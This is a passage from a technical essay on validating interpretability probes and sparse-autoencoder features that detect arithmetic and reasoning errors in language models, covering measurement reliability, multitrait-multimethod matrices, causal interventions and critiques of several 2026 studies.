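The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data that supplied $\Sigma$. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that it accounted for 98% of the variation in truthfulness probes' AUROC on new kinds of text, while the plain cosine accounted for 56%. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the result to other models and concepts, and proved that the relation between the weighted cosine and AUROC is close to linear when the classes are balanced and the scores are bell-shaped.

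Refitted probes can agree very closely by this measure. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), five refits of a detector for artificial images had a weighted cosine of 0.989. The toxicity probes might agree that closely or not at all, and their plain cosines aren't enough to tell which.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tests a probe's stability in a way that is convenient for small datasets. It retrains the probe on 200 random resamples of the 32 training pairs and calls the direction stable if the average cosine with the original exceeds 0.8. For an error probe, it would be better to compare the retrained probes' scores on held-out equations than their directions. The resamples also share most of their examples with the original set, which makes the probe look steadier than it is. Fitting two probes on separate halves of the data, with all examples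 from the same problem in the same half, is a harder and more informative test.

### How unreliability limits a correlation

Classical test theory treats each score as a true value plus random noise. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true values, and the correlation between two equivalent versions of the measure estimates it. If the noise in two measures is unrelated, then

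$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities. Psychologists call this attenuation.

Suppose a feature's scores for the same equations in two formats correlate at 0.49, and two annotators' ratings of the severity of each step's error correlate at 0.81. Noise would then limit the correlation between the feature's scores and one annotator's ratings to √(0.49 × 0.81) = 0.63, even if both measured exactly the same construct. An observed correlation of 0.45 would therefore correspond to a true correlation of 0.45/0.63, or 0.71.

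The easiest remedy is to average the feature's scores over several formats. If the scores for any two formats correlate at 0.49, the average over four has a reliability of 4 × 0.49 / (1 + 3 × 0.49) = 0.79, and the ceiling rises from 0.63 to 0.80.

Attenuation also threatens discriminant evidence, which is easier to overlook, because a poor measure of difficulty makes almost any feature look independent of difficulty. Suppose the same feature correlates at only 0.30 with difficulty, and the researcher concludes that it isn't a difficulty feature. If the difficulty estimate comes from a couple of attempts per problem and has a reliability of 0.36, the ceiling on the observed correlation is 0.42 and the true correlation is about 0.71.

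The correction for unreliability can overstate the correlation between a feature and a probe that read the same activations, because they probably share some of their noise, which already raises the observed correlation. The corrected value also depends on how reliability is estimated. Comparing two nearly identical formats might give a reliability of 0.99, which leaves almost nothing to correct. Researchers should therefore report the uncorrected correlations as well.

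### A matrix for errors and difficulty

Once we have estimated the reliabilities, we can build the multitrait-multimethod matrix that Campbell and Fiske proposed. The traits are arithmetic error, logical error and difficulty. We separate arithmetic and logical errors because Zhao and colleagues found that the internal signs of an error differ between kinds of task. We measure each trait with an SAE feature and a probe.

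The test set might be 600 steps from worked solutions, chosen so that false sums, invalid inferences and hard problems occur independently of each other. Otherwise the traits are correlated and the matrix is harder to read. The numbers below are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

| | SAE: arithmetic | SAE: logical | SAE: difficulty | Probe: arithmetic | Probe: logical | Probe: difficulty |
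|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE: arithmetic | (0.81) | | | | | |
| SAE: logical | 0.30 | (0.76) | | | | |
| SAE: difficulty | 0.35 | 0.38 | (0.85) | | | |
| Probe: arithmetic | **0.62** | 0.22 | 0.25 | (0.90) | | |
| Probe: logical | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.29 | 0.33 | (0.84) | |
| Probe: difficulty | 0.24 | 0.30 | **0.68** | 0.37 | 0.41 | (0.92) |

Campbell and Fiske had four criteria for reading such a table, and this one meets them all:

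- The bold values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. They run from 0.55 to 0.68. This is the convergent evidence.
- Each bold value should exceed the correlations that have neither trait nor method in common. The arithmetic feature correlates at 0.62 with the arithmetic probe, but only at 0.20 and 0.24 with the other probes.
- Each bold value should also exceed the correlations between that trait and others measured by the same method. For arithmetic error these are 0.30 and 0.35 among the SAE features, and 0.33 and 0.37 among the probes.
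- The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method measures them. In every block, arithmetic and logical error have the weakest link, and logical error and difficulty the strongest.

Correlations are a little higher within a method than across methods (0.35 against 0.24 and 0.25 for arithmetic error and difficulty). That gap is a sign of method variance, the part of a score that comes from how researchers measured the trait, and some method variance is normal.

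Now suppose the arithmetic feature correlates at 0.35 with the arithmetic probe and at 0.60 with the SAE's difficulty feature. With 600 independent steps, the confidence interval for 0.35 runs from about 0.28 to 0.42, so the correlation is clearly above zero and a paper could report it as convergent evidence. The feature still fails the third criterion badly, because its scores depend more on the method that produced them than on the trait they should measure.

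Noise doesn't explain this result. If the arithmetic feature has a reliability of 0.49 and the other two measures each have 0.81, correcting for attenuation raises the 0.35 correlation to 0.56, but it also raises the 0.60 correlation between the arithmetic and difficulty features to 0.95. These two features would then measure nearly the same thing, unless shared noise inflates their correlation.

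The correlation between the arithmetic feature and the difficulty probe helps identify the cause. If it is also high, say 0.50, the feature probably tracks difficulty. If it is near 0.10, the two SAE features more likely share something about the method, perhaps because the researcher picked both by comparing failed solutions with successful ones. The researcher would relabel the feature in the first case and run a new search in the second.

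A feature and a probe at the same layer are fairly similar methods. For arithmetic, checking with a calculator is a much better third method, and for difficulty, the pass rate on separate attempts can serve the same purpose. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied a version of these comparisons to 56 AI benchmarks, using models' results where psychologists would use people's.

### Uncertainty as a rival trait

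The matrix should also include uncertainty. Models tend to be less sure of answers that turn out to be wrong, so a feature that tracks uncertainty will predict errors even if it doesn't respond to the errors themselves.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, collected most of the measures needed to examine this, though on factual questions and not on reasoning. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". It then saw its own answer again and judged it correct or incorrect. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe to predict this verdict from the activation at the line break after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. The probe's score correlated with the other measures as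 follows:

| Measure | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the model's verdict | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Confidence in words | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Whether the answer was correct | 0.46 | Cannot vary |
| Probability the model gave the answer's tokens | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The probe is an excellent measure of the model's own verdict, but it fails Campbell and Fiske's comparisons as a measure of error because it tracks the verdict far more closely than whether the answer is right. The gap between 0.60 and 0.46 is weaker evidence than it seems, since a score with a bell-shaped distribution can correlate at no more than about 0.73 with a right-or-wrong label when three quarters of the answers are right. The column for wrong answers is clearer evidence, because the score still varies with the model's confidence even though every answer there is an error.

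The probe captures more than stated confidence, though. Among wrong answers, it predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.958, while confidence and token probability together reached 0.715. Across all answers, a baseline using vocabulary and length reached 0.564, little better than chance.

The correlation is 0.21 with token probability but 0.60 with stated confidence, so a researcher who measured uncertainty only by token probability might conclude that the two traits are separate. Ruling out uncertainty requires at least two measures of it.

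Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the probe is not a proxy for question difficulty, because its weights have a cosine of 0.007 with those of a probe for how reliably the model knows the answer. This is a plain cosine, and their own results show that two probes can have a low one and still predict the same verdicts. A verdict probe trained on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, had a cosine of 0.13 with the trivia probe, yet it predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934.

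Two other results support their argument better. A baseline that included the estimate of knowledge predicted whether the model would change its answer with an AUROC of 0.919, and adding the probe raised this to 0.958. And when the model judged several wrong answers to the same questions, it accepted 59% of its own, 31% of plausible ones written by another model and 2% of unrelated ones, differences that question difficulty can't explain.

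For false sums, the most useful test separates confidence from correctness. A researcher can collect sums that the model wrote by itself, note the probability it gave each result, and sort them into four groups by whether the model was confident or hesitant and whether the sum was true or false. An error feature should be high in both false groups, while an uncertainty feature will be high in both hesitant groups. Confident false sums may be scarce, but they are the most important ones for a monitor to catch because the model's stated confidence doesn't reveal them.

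### Correctness directions in ChainSearch

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) compares two definitions of correctness and three ways of finding a direction for it, all in one small model. The design resembles a multitrait-multimethod study but compares directions instead of scores.

Their task, ChainSearch, extends the number puzzle from the television show *Countdown*. The model gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and must reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Each move replaces two numbers with their result, and a BACK move restores an earlier position. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model might start with 6 × 75 = 450, undo that with a BACK move, then compute 10 × 50 = 500 and subtract 75.

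Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on such traces. It solved 71% of test puzzles, which left plenty of failures to study, and it was small enough to examine every attention head and layer. They kept all puzzles with the same target on the same side of each data split, because these puzzles often have nearly identical solutions.

They gave each position in a trace two labels:

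- Reachability is whether the current numbers can still produce the target without going back.
- Final-answer correctness is whether the trace ends with a right expression.

The two labels can disagree. In a smaller puzzle with only 1, 4 and 25 and a target of 101, the step 25 + 4 = 29 leaves only 29 and 1, which cannot make 101. If the model then goes back and finds 4 × 25 + 1, the trace still ends correctly. The step 25 + 4 = 29 is correct arithmetic, and neither label marks a false calculation, so a direction for either label would be a poor candidate for "arithmetic error".

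Linear probes predicted final-answer correctness above chance early in the trace, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The rise was similar in traces with at most eight BACK moves, so unusually long searches don't explain it. But by the end, a simple program could tell from the trace whether the search had reached its target. The early signal may come from the puzzle's difficulty, and the study has no question-only baseline or comparison of attempts at the same puzzle to rule this out.

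The team then compared the probe's weights with two other directions. One is the difference between the average activations of positive and negative cases. The other is a vector that they adjusted directly until adding it to the activations made a right final answer as likely as possible. They found the clearest agreement at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens:

- The mean-difference directions for reachability and for final-answer correctness had cosines of around 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees.
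- Directions for final-answer correctness stayed similar from one position in a calculation to the next.
- At a small number of heads, the directly adjusted vector overlapped substantially with the plane containing the other two directions. In most other components, the overlap was about what a random vector would have.

Cosines of 0.5 are plausible for constructs that are related but distinct, as Nwadike and colleagues say. The weak agreement between methods is a bigger problem for the claim that there is a single correctness direction, but it is less serious than it looks because these are again plain cosines. A probe adjusts for how activations vary and a difference of means doesn't, so their directions can differ even when they rank traces alike. The adjusted vector was also built to change the output, not to measure anything. Correlating the three sets of scores on the same held-out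 traces would be a fairer test.

Nwadike and colleagues also steered the model with all three kinds of direction, and none reliably improved its reasoning. These are results from three of the attention-head settings, each on 256 puzzles:

| Direction | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Directly adjusted vector | 5 | 3 |
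| Probe, all heads | 3 | 7 |

Each row is compatible with no effect. For the difference of means, the net gain is 0.4 percentage points, and the interval of roughly −1.9 to +2.7 allows a small benefit but rules out a large one. Results from other settings agree. Randomly chosen heads worked about as well as selected ones, reversing the direction didn't consistently reverse the effect, and steering at many points mostly produced more failures. The comparison of steering strengths used only 16 validation puzzles per setting, so the team may have missed better strengths.

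The null result counts against the claim that the model uses these directions to keep its reasoning correct. It provides little evidence about whether they measure correctness, because a direction can track correctness without affecting what the model does. The result also comes from a tiny model trained on one puzzle, and larger models may organise the same information differently.

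## Testing what causes the feature to fire and what the feature causes

ChainSearch (Nwadike et al.) could read correctness from the model's activations but could not reliably improve its reasoning by steering. So the claim that errors make a feature fire is separate from the claim that the feature changes what the model does, and each needs its own experiment.

### Paired edits

To find out whether errors make a feature fire, a researcher can turn a true step into a false one and record how much the feature's value changes. Almost any edit changes the activations, so the experiment also needs an edit of the same size that leaves the step true. Inequalities make it easy to construct both edits. Since 327 + 471 is 798, the line "327 + 471 > 700" is true. It becomes false if 700 changes to 800 and stays true if 700 changes to 600. Both edits replace one digit and change the number by 100.

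The false edit raises the number here, so a feature for large numbers would respond to it too. Lines with a "less than" sign reverse the direction. The scores below are invented:

| Original line | Score | After the false edit | After the true edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 327 + 471 > 700 | 0.4 | 2.9 (> 800) | 0.9 (> 600) |
| 327 + 471 < 800 | 0.6 | 2.3 (< 700) | 0.7 (< 900) |
| 512 + 236 > 700 | 0.5 | 2.4 (> 800) | 1.1 (> 600) |
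| 512 + 236 < 800 | 0.3 | 2.6 (< 700) | 0.7 (< 900) |

The estimate is the mean change after false edits minus the mean change after true edits:

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[f(x_i^{\text{false}}) - f(x_i)\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[f(x_i^{\text{true}}) - f(x_i)\right] = 2.1 - 0.4 = 1.7$$

The starting scores cancel out because both edits begin from the same line. They are still worth reporting, since they show that a harmless edit raises this feature by 0.4 on average. A confidence interval should come from resampling whole sums.

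Changing one digit of a true sum always makes it false, so comparing harmless edits with errors requires changing two digits. For example, a researcher can change 327 + 471 = 798 to 317 + 471 = 788, which is true, or to 337 + 471 = 788, which is false. The study that proposed an error-detection direction for DeepSeek R1 compared altered numbers with the originals but included no harmless edits, so part of the difference it found may reflect altered numbers in general.

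Editing a line to make it false can also change more than whether the line is true. Bertolazzi and colleagues built 6,000 pairs of prompts from each of eight templates, with a wrong number in one prompt of each pair. The wrong number also made the working disagree with the answer, so the attention heads that compare digits would have looked like error detectors if only these pairs had been used.

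A positive estimate could still arise because the feature responds to surprising text rather than to errors. A further test is to reverse the edit, using sums that the model got wrong on its own. Correcting the result should lower an error feature's activation more than replacing it with another wrong number does.

Paired edits only work for a feature measured at the edited digit or later. These models process text from left to right, so the edit cannot affect activations at earlier positions.

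### Removing, steering and patching

A probe can find information that the rest of the model ignores, so finding a feature with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes can recover the state of the board from its activations, but a powerful enough probe could compute the board from a record of the moves, even if the model never did. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers changed the activations that the probes read, and the model's predicted moves changed as expected. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, so accuracy alone cannot show which direction the model uses, if any.

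Let $\hat{w}$ be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, so that the feature's value is $f = \hat{w}\cdot h$. The three usual interventions replace the activation $h$ as follows:

- Removal, or ablation, subtracts the feature: $h' = h - f\hat{w}$.
- Steering adds a chosen amount of it: $h' = h + \alpha\hat{w}$.
- Patching gives it the value from another run: $h' = h + (f_{\text{other}} - f)\hat{w}$.

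Suppose the feature's value is 3 on a false line, 0.5 on the true version of that line, and 1 on average over ordinary text. Removing the feature sets its value to 0, which may be unusual for this model, so researchers often set it to the average of 1 instead. Patching from the true version sets it to 0.5, a value the model produced on nearly the same text. Steering with $\alpha = 10$ sets it to 13.

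| Test | What an effect shows | What could hide a real role |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The output depended on the feature for these inputs | Another feature or position carries the same information |
| Steering | Changing the feature can change the output | The layer, position or strength was wrong |
| Patching | Some of the difference between the two runs passes through the feature | The model had already copied the information elsewhere |

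All three tests need an outcome that the feature should affect. If a model has just written 327 + 471 = 788, removing a working error signal should make the model less likely to write "Wait" or call the line wrong. There is no reason to expect the removal to correct the sum.

Kumaran and colleagues chose a suitable outcome for trivia questions, the model's verdict on its own answer. They measured how well the verdict separated right answers from wrong ones with d′, which is zero when there is no separation. When they replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activation at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring it at the line break after the answer brought d′ back to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring it at two later positions recovered none of the loss, even though a probe could also predict the verdict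 from those positions.

By contrast, removing the activation at the line break, by replacing it with an average, had almost no effect. The last token of the answer carried much of the same information. At layer 27, removing the activation at that token left d′ at 0.82, and removing both left it at 0.31. Testing the line break alone would therefore have missed its contribution. Because Kumaran and colleagues replaced whole activations, their results show that the position matters but do not show whether their probe's particular direction does.

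Researchers can instead remove only the probe's direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) attributes this test to Elazar and colleagues, who measured how much a model's performance changed after removing directions a probe had found. But the probe's weights are a poor guide to which SAE features to remove. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe into SAE features and found that those best aligned with the probe need not be the ones the model uses. They found substantially more of the influential features when they also considered how the features activate.

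### How large interventions mislead

An intervention can create activations that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each coordinate's value occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues also found such shifts in three common methods used on real models, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction.

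Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate parts of the network that play no role on ordinary text, so the output may change in the expected way but through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The risk is presumably greater with larger interventions, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Templeton and colleagues held their code-error feature at three times its normal maximum, and the model invented an error message. This shows what the feature can do at that strength, but it may do less at the values it takes on real bugs.

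Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could notice the problem. They planted extra pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention produced unusual activations. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

On a task about choosing "he" or "she", measuring how far edited activations were from natural ones failed to identify the misleading successes. The AUROC was only 0.21 to 0.46, because the misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen's test restricts later units to the range they show on ordinary text that leads to the same answer, then measures how much the model's preference for that answer shrinks. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted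 pathways pushed individual units outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions appeared to depend on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one method. That method searches for the direction whose replacement best produces the expected answer, and in this case the search excluded the most obvious directions. These figures may be too low because the check cannot detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. An ordinary patch between two similar texts is probably still fairly safe, but a direction optimised to have an effect deserves more suspicion.

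When intervening on an error feature, it makes sense to keep its value within the range seen on real text and to repeat the intervention with random vectors of the same size. Accuracy on unrelated questions should stay the same. The steering in Ma and Liang would have failed this accuracy check, because it pushed scores on multiple-choice science questions below chance.

### The error signal in Yuan and colleagues' probes

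*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Yuan, Su and colleagues, makes claims about both detection and use. They trained a linear probe on 100 MATH problems to predict, from the activation at the last token of a solution, whether the final answer was wrong. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for checking whether five answers from the model agreed and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. That confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally but express confidence in their wrong answers.

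Yuan and colleagues tested nine models but report AUROCs on new problems for five. The 0.95 is the highest of these, and the others are 0.72, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.85. The smallest model scored 0.92 in cross-validation on the training problems but only 0.72 on new ones.

The abstract says that a text classifier reached 0.59 "on the same data" and reports a gap of 0.20. That gap does not use the 0.95, which would make it 0.36. It compares a probe on the first step of each solution with a text classifier on the same first step:

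$$0.787 - 0.590 = 0.197$$

This comparison is fair, but it leaves the 0.95 without a text baseline. The full solution's text contains all the working and the answer, so a classifier that read it might also do much better than 0.59. The paper also reports that the first step gives 98% of the full solution's performance, but this comes from an analysis of 89 problems in which the full solution reached only 0.80.

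Yuan and colleagues did run a difficulty control. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem:

| Model | Cohen's d | Mean score, wrong | Mean score, right | Problems with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 18 |
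| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.30 | Not given | Not given | 14 |

These values don't match the range of 0.55 to 0.83 that the text gives for d. In three models, the probe seems to pick up something beyond difficulty. In the 14-billion-parameter model the difference is tiny, and in the DeepSeek model it has the wrong sign but isn't significant (p = 0.447). If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, so much of the 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B probably comes from telling hard problems from easy ones. The paper doesn't report a similar comparison for the first-step probe, so difficulty could explain the 0.20 gap.

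### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the models' answers in four ways. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Attempt | Condition | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | No change | 53 | 60 |
| | Error direction removed (α = 1) | 55 | 61 |
| | Error direction strongly reversed (α = 8) | 47 | 64 |
| Choosing among 12 solutions | At random | 56 | 72 |
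| | Lowest probe score | 62 | 70 |
| | Majority vote | 75 | 75 |
| Asking the model to revise | No revision | 60 | 70 |
| | Every answer | 57 | 67 |
| | Only answers known to be wrong | 61 | 71 |
| Patching from a right solution | No change | 65 | 33 |
| | Activation replaced | 35 | 33 |
| | Half-and-half blend | 0 | 7 |
| | Error direction subtracted instead (α = 0.5) | 65 | 47 |

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. Only steering and patching test whether it is causal, because the other two attempts don't change the activations. Using the probe to choose among solutions to the same problem is another within-problem test, and the probe did little better than random choice for one model and slightly worse for the other. The revision results are more informative about the models than about the probe. Even when the researchers asked for revision only where the answer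 was known to be wrong, accuracy rose by just one point, so a perfect detector would have looked useless too.

The steering formula is $h' = h - \alpha(h\cdot\hat{w})\hat{w}$, so α = 1 removes the component along the direction ŵ, and α = 8 reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. Neither setting clearly improved the accuracy of the answers, which counts against the idea that the direction controls whether the reasoning succeeds. But a model could use an error signal to decide when to recheck a step even if the signal can't repair the step, and Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often the models rechecked their work.

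The patching result is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The paper describes patching as the strongest causal test, but the method replaced or blended the whole activation, which also carries information about the words just written. Inserting activations from a different solution would therefore disturb the text regardless of what happened to the error signal. For the smaller model, a half-and-half blend was worse than full replacement, perhaps because averaging two natural activations does not produce a natural one.

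For the larger model, subtracting only the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, a gain the paper does not discuss. The percentages in that column are consistent with a test on 15 problems, which would make the gain two problems. Fifteen problems would be far too few to show an effect or rule one out.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure for false answers to trivia questions. Roy and colleagues steered seven models along probe-derived directions at six strengths, and none of the 42 combinations corrected any wrong answers. They suggest that either the direction accompanies false answers without causing them, or changing one layer at one position is the wrong intervention. The absence of any corrections gives some support to the second explanation, because steering that changes many answers should correct a few by luck, as it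 did in ChainSearch. A third possibility is that the models had not learned the correct answers, which steering along a truth direction cannot supply.

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) corrected some wrong solutions by steering selected neurons, but this also made some correct solutions wrong. The method therefore intervenes only when a classifier predicts failure from the activations on the prompt. That classifier is another question-only probe, with an AUROC of 0.83 on problems from the AIME competition.

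### Circuit-based reasoning verification

Zhao and colleagues tried to find errors in the way a model computes a step. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, has four stages:

1. They replaced every MLP sublayer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time.
2. For each reasoning step, they built an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features and the candidate next tokens. Its links estimate how strongly each node influences others.
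3. They kept the most influential part of the graph and summarised it in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. The summary also included the model's uncertainty about the next token.
4. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

The steps came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. For the two artificial tasks, a step entered the dataset only if a language model and a program gave it the same label. The GSM8K labels came from the language model alone. On the artificial tasks, the model's labels matched people's for 84% of the steps checked. Agreement beyond chance was only fair (kappa 0.26) because almost all steps were correct.

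The table gives the AUROC for each test set. For Boolean expressions, the best baseline was the probability of the most likely next token. For the other two tasks, it was an energy score computed from all the next-token scores.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Trained on arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Trained on GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
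| Trained on all three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best baseline | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best probe on activations | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The method beat every baseline on the task it was trained for but transferred poorly. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions did only slightly better than chance on word problems, which also consist largely of arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different signatures in different domains. The results are also consistent with a classifier that had learned what unusual steps look like in one text format. In either case, "reasoning error" is too broad a label for any of the three single-task classifiers.

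None of the baselines used the step's text or length. Longer texts can add tokens and features to a graph, so some of the graph measurements may reflect length. Difficulty is less of a concern for the arithmetic task, because the method still outperformed the baselines when the team compared expressions with the same number of operations.

Zhao and colleagues also built the graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being classified. The AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on Boolean expressions and from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic. On the word problems in GSM8K it was 0.70 both times, so seeing the finished step did not help. Most of the signal therefore exists before the error does. The classifier seems to recognise situations in which the model is likely to go wrong more than it recognises the mistakes themselves.

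The paper's causal evidence consists of two corrected examples. In the first, 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied too early, and a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. When the team set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In the second, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly reached 41 but then wrote −1 − 41 = −42. When the team amplified a multiplication feature, the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

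Zhao and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They don't report how many other cases they tried or what happens to correct solutions under the same changes. The examples support the label "multiplication" for these features, since one change discouraged multiplication and the other encouraged it. An error label isn't supported, because a high value accompanied the mistake in one case and its correction in the other. The examples also don't test the classifier's signatures, which summarise whole graphs.

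### Whether a valid detector needs a causal role

Researchers disagree about whether a feature that the model does not use can count as an error feature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, under which a system represents a property only if its activations carry information about it and the system uses that information for its task. The paper's own conditions are similar. By this standard, a probe that reads information the model does not use has not found a representation of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

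Yuan and colleagues compare their probe to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. Borsboom's account also requires only that the attribute cause the reading, and leaves open what the reading causes. A company that wants to flag false sums needs a feature that responds to them, and whether the model uses that feature makes little difference to the flags.

The evidence needed should depend on the claim. Claiming that "this feature responds to false sums" requires paired edits and controls for rival explanations, but not steering. Claiming that "the model notices its false sums" or has "hidden error awareness" requires evidence that the model uses the feature. Use could also matter in practice, because a signal the model relies on may be more likely to survive further training than one it doesn't use, though none of these studies tests this.

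A causal role is not enough to establish validity either. Bertolazzi and colleagues took prompts containing solutions in which the same wrong number appeared twice, which their models usually accepted as valid. They then patched in the activations of six attention heads from a prompt in which the two numbers disagreed, using six randomly chosen heads as a control. The models became much better at rejecting the wrong solutions. These heads strongly influence the verdict "invalid", but they respond to mismatched numbers and not to a false sum that is repeated consistently, so a researcher with only the patching results could have mislabeled them "error detectors".

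### What Lin and Liu ask authors to state

Causal claims also depend on assumptions that an experiment does not test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims causation or only association.
2. If it claims causation, name the strategy that supports the claim.
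3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

A successful intervention can fit several explanations. A patch can work through a normally dormant pathway. Steering can show that a feature matters without showing that it is a basic unit of the model. If removing a feature has no effect, the model may hold the information in several places.

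Lin and Liu examined ten papers, including those by Templeton and colleagues and Dunefsky and colleagues. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, six discussed them in part, and none fully tested whether its causal claim could be false. Lin and Liu did not choose the papers at random, and only one person coded them. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. They also found that 19 to 26 of the papers offered a performance measure as evidence for a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, depending on how strictly the coders' disagreements were resolved. The omission is therefore common among prominent papers, but these counts do not measure how common it is in the field.

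Lin and Liu acknowledge the objection that such sections could become a formality, but one would be useful for the claim that an error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". That claim assumes that if a model uses a signal, changing the signal would make its answers more accurate. The assumption is easy to question once it is written down, because a model might use the signal only to decide when to check its work. That possibility would be a reason to measure rechecking as well as accuracy.

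## Assessing an arithmetic-error detector from start to finish

The probe that Sun and colleagues trained to predict wrong sums is a good case for trying all these checks together. The task is narrow, and a calculator can label every answer. The study omits most of the checks, but it describes its data in unusual detail, enough to work out what some of them might show.

### The probe and its results

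Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, two worked examples and then a new problem adding two three-digit numbers whose total was below 1,000. They recorded the model's activation at the equals sign, just before the answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token was the answer's hundreds digit, and the probes had to predict whether that digit would be wrong.

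The model was tested on 319,972 sums, nearly all the possible ones for this task, and got 3,329 (1.04%) wrong. All but one of the mistakes had a wrong hundreds digit, so a label based on that digit alone catches almost all of them here. At most one answer had the first digit right and a later digit wrong, as in answering 788 for 327 + 471, for example.

To get enough errors, Sun and colleagues put together 800 sums, about half of them with wrong answers, and balanced them by the first digit of the model's answer. They trained on 560 and tested on 240. There were five detectors:

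- Three of them pair a probe for the digit the model will write with a probe for the correct digit, and signal an error when the two disagree. The pairs are circular probes, logistic regressions or small neural networks.
- One trains two circular probes jointly and turns the difference between their angles into a prediction.
- One is a single small neural network trained directly on whether the answer was right.

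A circular probe uses two directions, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and converts an angle into a digit:

$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

This suits Gemma, because in its late layers the activations for different hundreds digits lie roughly around a circle.

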